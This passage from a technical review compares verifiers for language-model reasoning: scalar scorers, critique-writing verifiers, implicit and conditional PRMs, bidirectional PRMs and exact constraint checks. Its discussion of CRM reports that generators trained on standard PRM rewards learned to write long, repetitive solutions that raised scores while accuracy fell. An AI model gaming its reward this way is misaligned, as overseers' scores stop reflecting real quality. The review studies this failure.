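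The difference in compute is much clearer. Generating 32 traces for an AIME problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scalar scoring added 2%. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes critiques, added more than 150% with one critique per trace. On one GPU, generation took 1,434 seconds, scalar scoring took 1.7 seconds, and two Heimdall critiques per trace took 3,424 seconds.

At equal compute, the scalar verifier with voting beat Heimdall by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. Heimdall, which Montgomery and colleagues also combined with the pessimistic rule, did better only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, enough to sample and score about 34 traces with the scalar verifier. At that point, extra candidates add little, so better checking helps more.

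The paper's headline gap of 15.3 points was measured at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. By the team's timings, that is long enough to sample and score 16 traces with the scalar verifier, but to generate and check only one with Heimdall. Checking one trace can't change the answer, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of having 16 candidates. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can check about four traces, the gap is 2.8 points.

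A small head can save no more compute than the verifier it replaces would use. If a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that reads only final solutions adds 2% to the compute, replacing it with HSRM's head saves at most that 2%. The saving is larger when the alternative is a 7-billion-parameter PRM, or when the verifier has to read the whole thinking section.

### Step scores from likelihood ratios

ReProbe and PQM need step labels. An implicit PRM, by contrast, gets step scores from final-answer labels alone. It has no scoring head. Instead, it compares the probability that a trained language model $\pi$ gives a trace with the probability from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started. The probability of a trace $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-ratio splits into a sum:

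$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is step $t$ and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training fits the sum of the terms to the outcome label, and each term then serves as a step score. If the reference model gives "18 − 2 = 14" a probability of 0.10 after line 2 and the trained model gives it 0.005, the step's score is $\beta\ln 0.05$, or about $-3\beta$.

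The loss constrains only the total of the step scores. A score of −3 on the bad step fits the label as well as −1.5 on each of two steps, so how the total is divided depends on how the network generalises.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trained an implicit PRM and an ordinary ORM on the same Math-Shepherd traces, with the same backbone and only outcome labels. In best-of-N with 128 traces per problem, the two were about equal. The implicit PRM averaged 57.2% and the ORM 56.8% over two models and two data sets. In beam search with 100 samples, the implicit PRM averaged 38.8% and the ORM 44.5%, and the implicit PRM scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On this data, its step scores were therefore a worse guide to unfinished traces than an ORM's score for the same prefix.

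### Why a linear head generalises better

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of a similar gap in reward models for whole responses. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit models apply a linear head to the last hidden state.

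One possible explanation is that an implicit model has to learn to write correct answers, which can be harder than recognising them. The team tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but never generated a valid route. This rules out the explanation for that task. The team also proved that an implicit model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them.

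Their own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. The theory assumes fixed hidden states, which makes the explicit model a linear head on a frozen backbone. After one training step on a correct response with state $h^+$ and a wrong one with state $h^-$, the explicit score of a new response with state $h$ changes in proportion to

$$h\cdot(h^+-h^-).$$

If the states capture meaning, a paraphrase of the correct response gains too, even if it shares no words with it.

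The implicit model behaves differently, as the simplest case shows. A language model has one row of output weights $u_v$ for each token $v$. For two one-token answers $a$ and $b$ to the same problem, the normalising terms cancel:

$$\log\pi(a\mid x)-\log\pi(b\mid x)=(u_a-u_b)\cdot h_x.$$

Training on this pair therefore changes only the rows for $a$ and $b$. The weights for other tokens stay the same, and the model ranks answers made of those tokens no better than chance. With longer responses, training can lower the score of a paraphrase of the correct answer.

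In an experiment on statements of agreement and disagreement, explicit and implicit models both reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to about 2%. The researchers also trained both types on ordinary chat data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Explicit models usually did better after paraphrasing or translation, but implicit models did equally well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

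This is good evidence for reading a score from hidden states, and the theory covers a frozen backbone combined with a ranking loss. The evidence is limited for step-level verifiers because the experiments trained the whole network and scored only complete responses. The guarantee for the linear head also requires the frozen states to separate good responses from bad ones.

### Tying each step to the outcome

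PQM's ranking loss orders steps but doesn't say how a step score relates to the chance of a correct answer. The conditional reward model (CRM) of Zhang and colleagues supplies this link. At each step it predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the trace goes wrong at step $t$ if it has been right so far. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that nothing has gone wrong by step $t$ is

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr).$$

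At the last step $T$, $S(T)$ is the predicted probability of a correct final answer. The reward for a step is $\log(1-h(t))$, so the rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. For the pen trace, the predictions might be:

| Line | $h(t)$ | $S(t)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 6 × 3 = 18 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 2. The discount applies | 0.05 | 0.92 | −0.05 |
| 3. 18 − 2 = 14 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −2.30 |
| 4. The pens cost $14 | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.51 |

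The rewards sum to −2.90, which is the logarithm of the final 0.055, and line 3 accounts for most of it.

CRM is closer to an ordinary PRM than this derivation suggests. For a correct trace, the loss is $-\log S(T)=-\sum_t\log(1-h(t))$. For a trace whose first error is at step $z$, the main term is

$$-\log h(z)-\sum_{t<z}\log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

Together these terms are binary cross-entropy on the step labels up to and including the first error. The only other term, $-\log(1-S(T))$ for wrong traces, is already small once $h(z)$ is close to 1. A standard PRM trained only up to the first error, with its step scores multiplied together, would be almost the same verifier and the most informative baseline.

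CRM relies heavily on labels for the first error. Its best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 was 56.6% with all of the labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 38.2% with none. Without the labels, it did worse than both the ORM (49.2%) and a majority vote (44.8%). So the link to the outcome doesn't let CRM locate errors from final answers alone.

The team trained CRM, a standard PRM and PQM on the same data with the same backbones. The table shows average accuracy for the two ways of using the scores at test time and for reinforcement learning with step scores as the only reward. The last column averages MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench and leaves out three contest sets with only 30 or 40 problems each.

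| Verifier | Best-of-128 | Beam search, 100 samples | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 59.5% | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| PQM | 59.9% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| CRM | 61.1% | 48.3% | 52.4% |

CRM's lead is small in best-of-N, larger in beam search, and largest in reinforcement learning, where CRM also did slightly better than a reward that only checks final answers (50.9%). Combining the two rewards gave 55.2%. But on AIME 2024, adding the answer check to CRM lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, or from 13 problems to 10, which shows how noisy the contest results are.

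With the standard PRM or PQM as the reward, the generator learned to write long, repetitive solutions whose scores rose while accuracy fell. This did not happen with CRM. Zhang and colleagues credit its more precise attribution of the outcome to individual steps, but the sign of the reward may matter as much. CRM's step reward, $\log(1-h(t))$, is never positive, so an extra step can't raise the total, whereas a sum of positive step scores grows with every added step.

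The same property means $S(t)$ can only fall, so CRM can't reward a generator for correcting a mistake. $S(t)$ also isn't the continuation value, although the team describes it as the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. After a correct first step, $S(1)$ should be near 1 even if the generator is likely to make a mistake later. This makes $S(t)$ unreliable for comparing prefixes of different lengths.

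CRM needs only one number per step, so its loss could be used to train a small head on frozen states, but the published experiments retrained the whole backbone.

### Reading the trace backwards as well

The hidden state at the end of a step contains no information about later steps, even though a later contradiction may reveal an early mistake. The bidirectional PRM (BiPRM) of Zhang and colleagues adds this information by using one network to process the steps in both normal and reverse order. A small gate, which adds 0.3% to the parameters, then weights the two scores for each step. On average, it gives more weight to the reverse-order score for early steps and to the normal-order score for late ones. The left-to-right baselines from the same work also appear in the comparison of losses above.

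Two passes use twice the compute of one, so the fairest baseline is a pair of ordinary PRMs trained with different seeds. The averages below cover two pointwise losses, three generators, two data sets and best-of-N with 8 to 128 traces, all with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the backbone:

| Verifier | Passes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 1 | 46.9% |
| Reversed order | 1 | 46.3% |
| Two normal-order PRMs | 2 | 47.7% |
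| Two reversed-order PRMs | 2 | 47.7% |
| Both orders, plain average | 2 | 49.8% |
| Both orders, with the gate (BiPRM) | 2 | 50.9% |

At equal compute, using both orders added about two points, and the gate added another. With each of three losses, BiPRM also located faulty steps on ProcessBench better than a normal-order PRM, but that baseline used half as much compute.

An example from the paper is less convincing than these averages. A sequence starts at 1, and each later term is twice the previous one plus 1. The trace correctly lists 3, 7 and 15 as the next terms, then wrongly guesses the formula $2n-1$. The normal-order PRM scored the guess 1.00 and the reversed-order PRM scored it 0.29. But the normal-order PRM already had enough information to reject the guess, because $2n-1$ gives 5 for the third term and the first step lists it as 7.

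Running both orders in one batch increased scoring time by only 5%, from 28.0 to 29.4 milliseconds per solution. The model was small, and the doubled computation would probably add more time on a busy GPU. The slowdown would also be greater for a verifier that reuses the generator's states, because the generator never processes the steps in reverse, so scoring would need an extra pass. Reading backwards from the answer also requires a finished trace, so it doesn't help with early stopping.

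Verifiers can use later steps with less compute. The small Transformer in HSRM's head already combines the stored states of all steps, so a version with one output per step could let later steps affect the scores of earlier ones. Nobody has tested this version against BiPRM.

### Adding exact checks

A program can detect some errors without a learned verifier. For example, it can add up the costs of a travel plan and compare the total with the budget. A scorer that reads each step alone can't detect that a plan is over budget, because each day may look fine by itself. Manchingal and colleagues make this argument about step scores in general, but a verifier that reads the whole prefix has all the earlier costs in its input. It would still have to learn to add them reliably.

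Their system adds an exact penalty to the learned score:

$$E=\mu+\lambda C.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average output of their five-adapter encoder, where lower is better, and $C$ measures how far a plan violates its constraints. They compared the two parts on TravelPlanner, a set of planning tasks, with the same 32 candidates for every method:

| How the system chose a plan | Average violation |
|---|---|
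| At random | 0.231 |
| Learned score alone | 0.058 |
| Learned score and exact check | 0.046 |
| Exact check alone | 0.038 |
| Best possible choice | 0.028 |

The learned score removed most of the violations, but adding it to the exact check gave a worse result than the check alone. The measure favours the check because it is based only on constraint violations, which are all the check tests. The team says the learned score also covers qualities that the constraints leave out, and language-model judges rated the chosen plans above those with the fewest violations.

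The weighted sum lets a good learned score outweigh a real violation. Suppose plan A has $\mu=-3$ and $C=0.1$, while plan B has $\mu=-1$ and no violation. With $\lambda=2$, the value the team used, A gets −2.8 and B gets −1, so the system chooses A for its lower score even though it breaks a rule. The system could avoid this by running the check first and using the learned score only to choose among the plans that pass.

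Someone has to write these checks for every new task. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work without a trained scorer. A language model translates a trace into a small formal language that separates calculations from logical deductions. A program redoes the calculations, checks that each step uses only earlier results, and tests any constraints it can evaluate. For the pen trace, it would compute 18 − 2 = 16 and reject the stated 14. Language models check the remaining steps, and the generator can try up to five times to repair the errors they find.

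The translation can introduce errors. A translator given a faulty trace may leave out the constraint that the trace violates. A separate call therefore extracts the facts and constraints from the problem alone. On 150 planning tasks, this raised the success rate from 88.4% to 94.7%. On 150 questions about family relationships, which have few explicit constraints, accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

With the same model in every role, VeryTrace performed much better on planning tasks than a method in which the model generates its own checking questions, but not on family-relationship tasks. This is what one would expect if the exact checks help, though Zhong and colleagues did not match the two methods' compute. VeryTrace needs several calls to a large language model for each trace, while the calculations themselves take almost no compute.

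### Conditions that favour each design

If a program can test the property that matters, the evidence suggests that testing it directly is better than relying on a learned score. The score is then useful mainly for choosing among candidates that pass.

For problems with short answers that a program can't check without an answer key, the choice between scalar scores and written critiques depends on the compute available per problem. There is better evidence for combining a scalar score with voting at small and moderate compute budgets. Verifiers that write critiques do better once sampling more traces has stopped helping. They are also a reasonable choice when step labels are scarce but a strong reasoning model is available to write training critiques.

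When there are plenty of first-error labels and enough compute to retrain a backbone, CRM has the best results of these designs for beam search and as a training reward. Those results come from one research team and need replication, preferably with the masked PRM as a baseline. Good evidence supports using BiPRM to rank finished mathematics solutions when there is enough compute for a second pass. When only outcome labels are available, an ORM with a scoring head is a safer choice than an implicit PRM, except perhaps when the subject changes after training.

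A small head on the generator's own hidden states has its clearest advantage while the generator is still writing a trace. ThinkPRM and BiPRM would have to reprocess the growing text at every check, whereas STEP needs only a hidden state the generator has just computed. The advantage is much smaller for finished traces.
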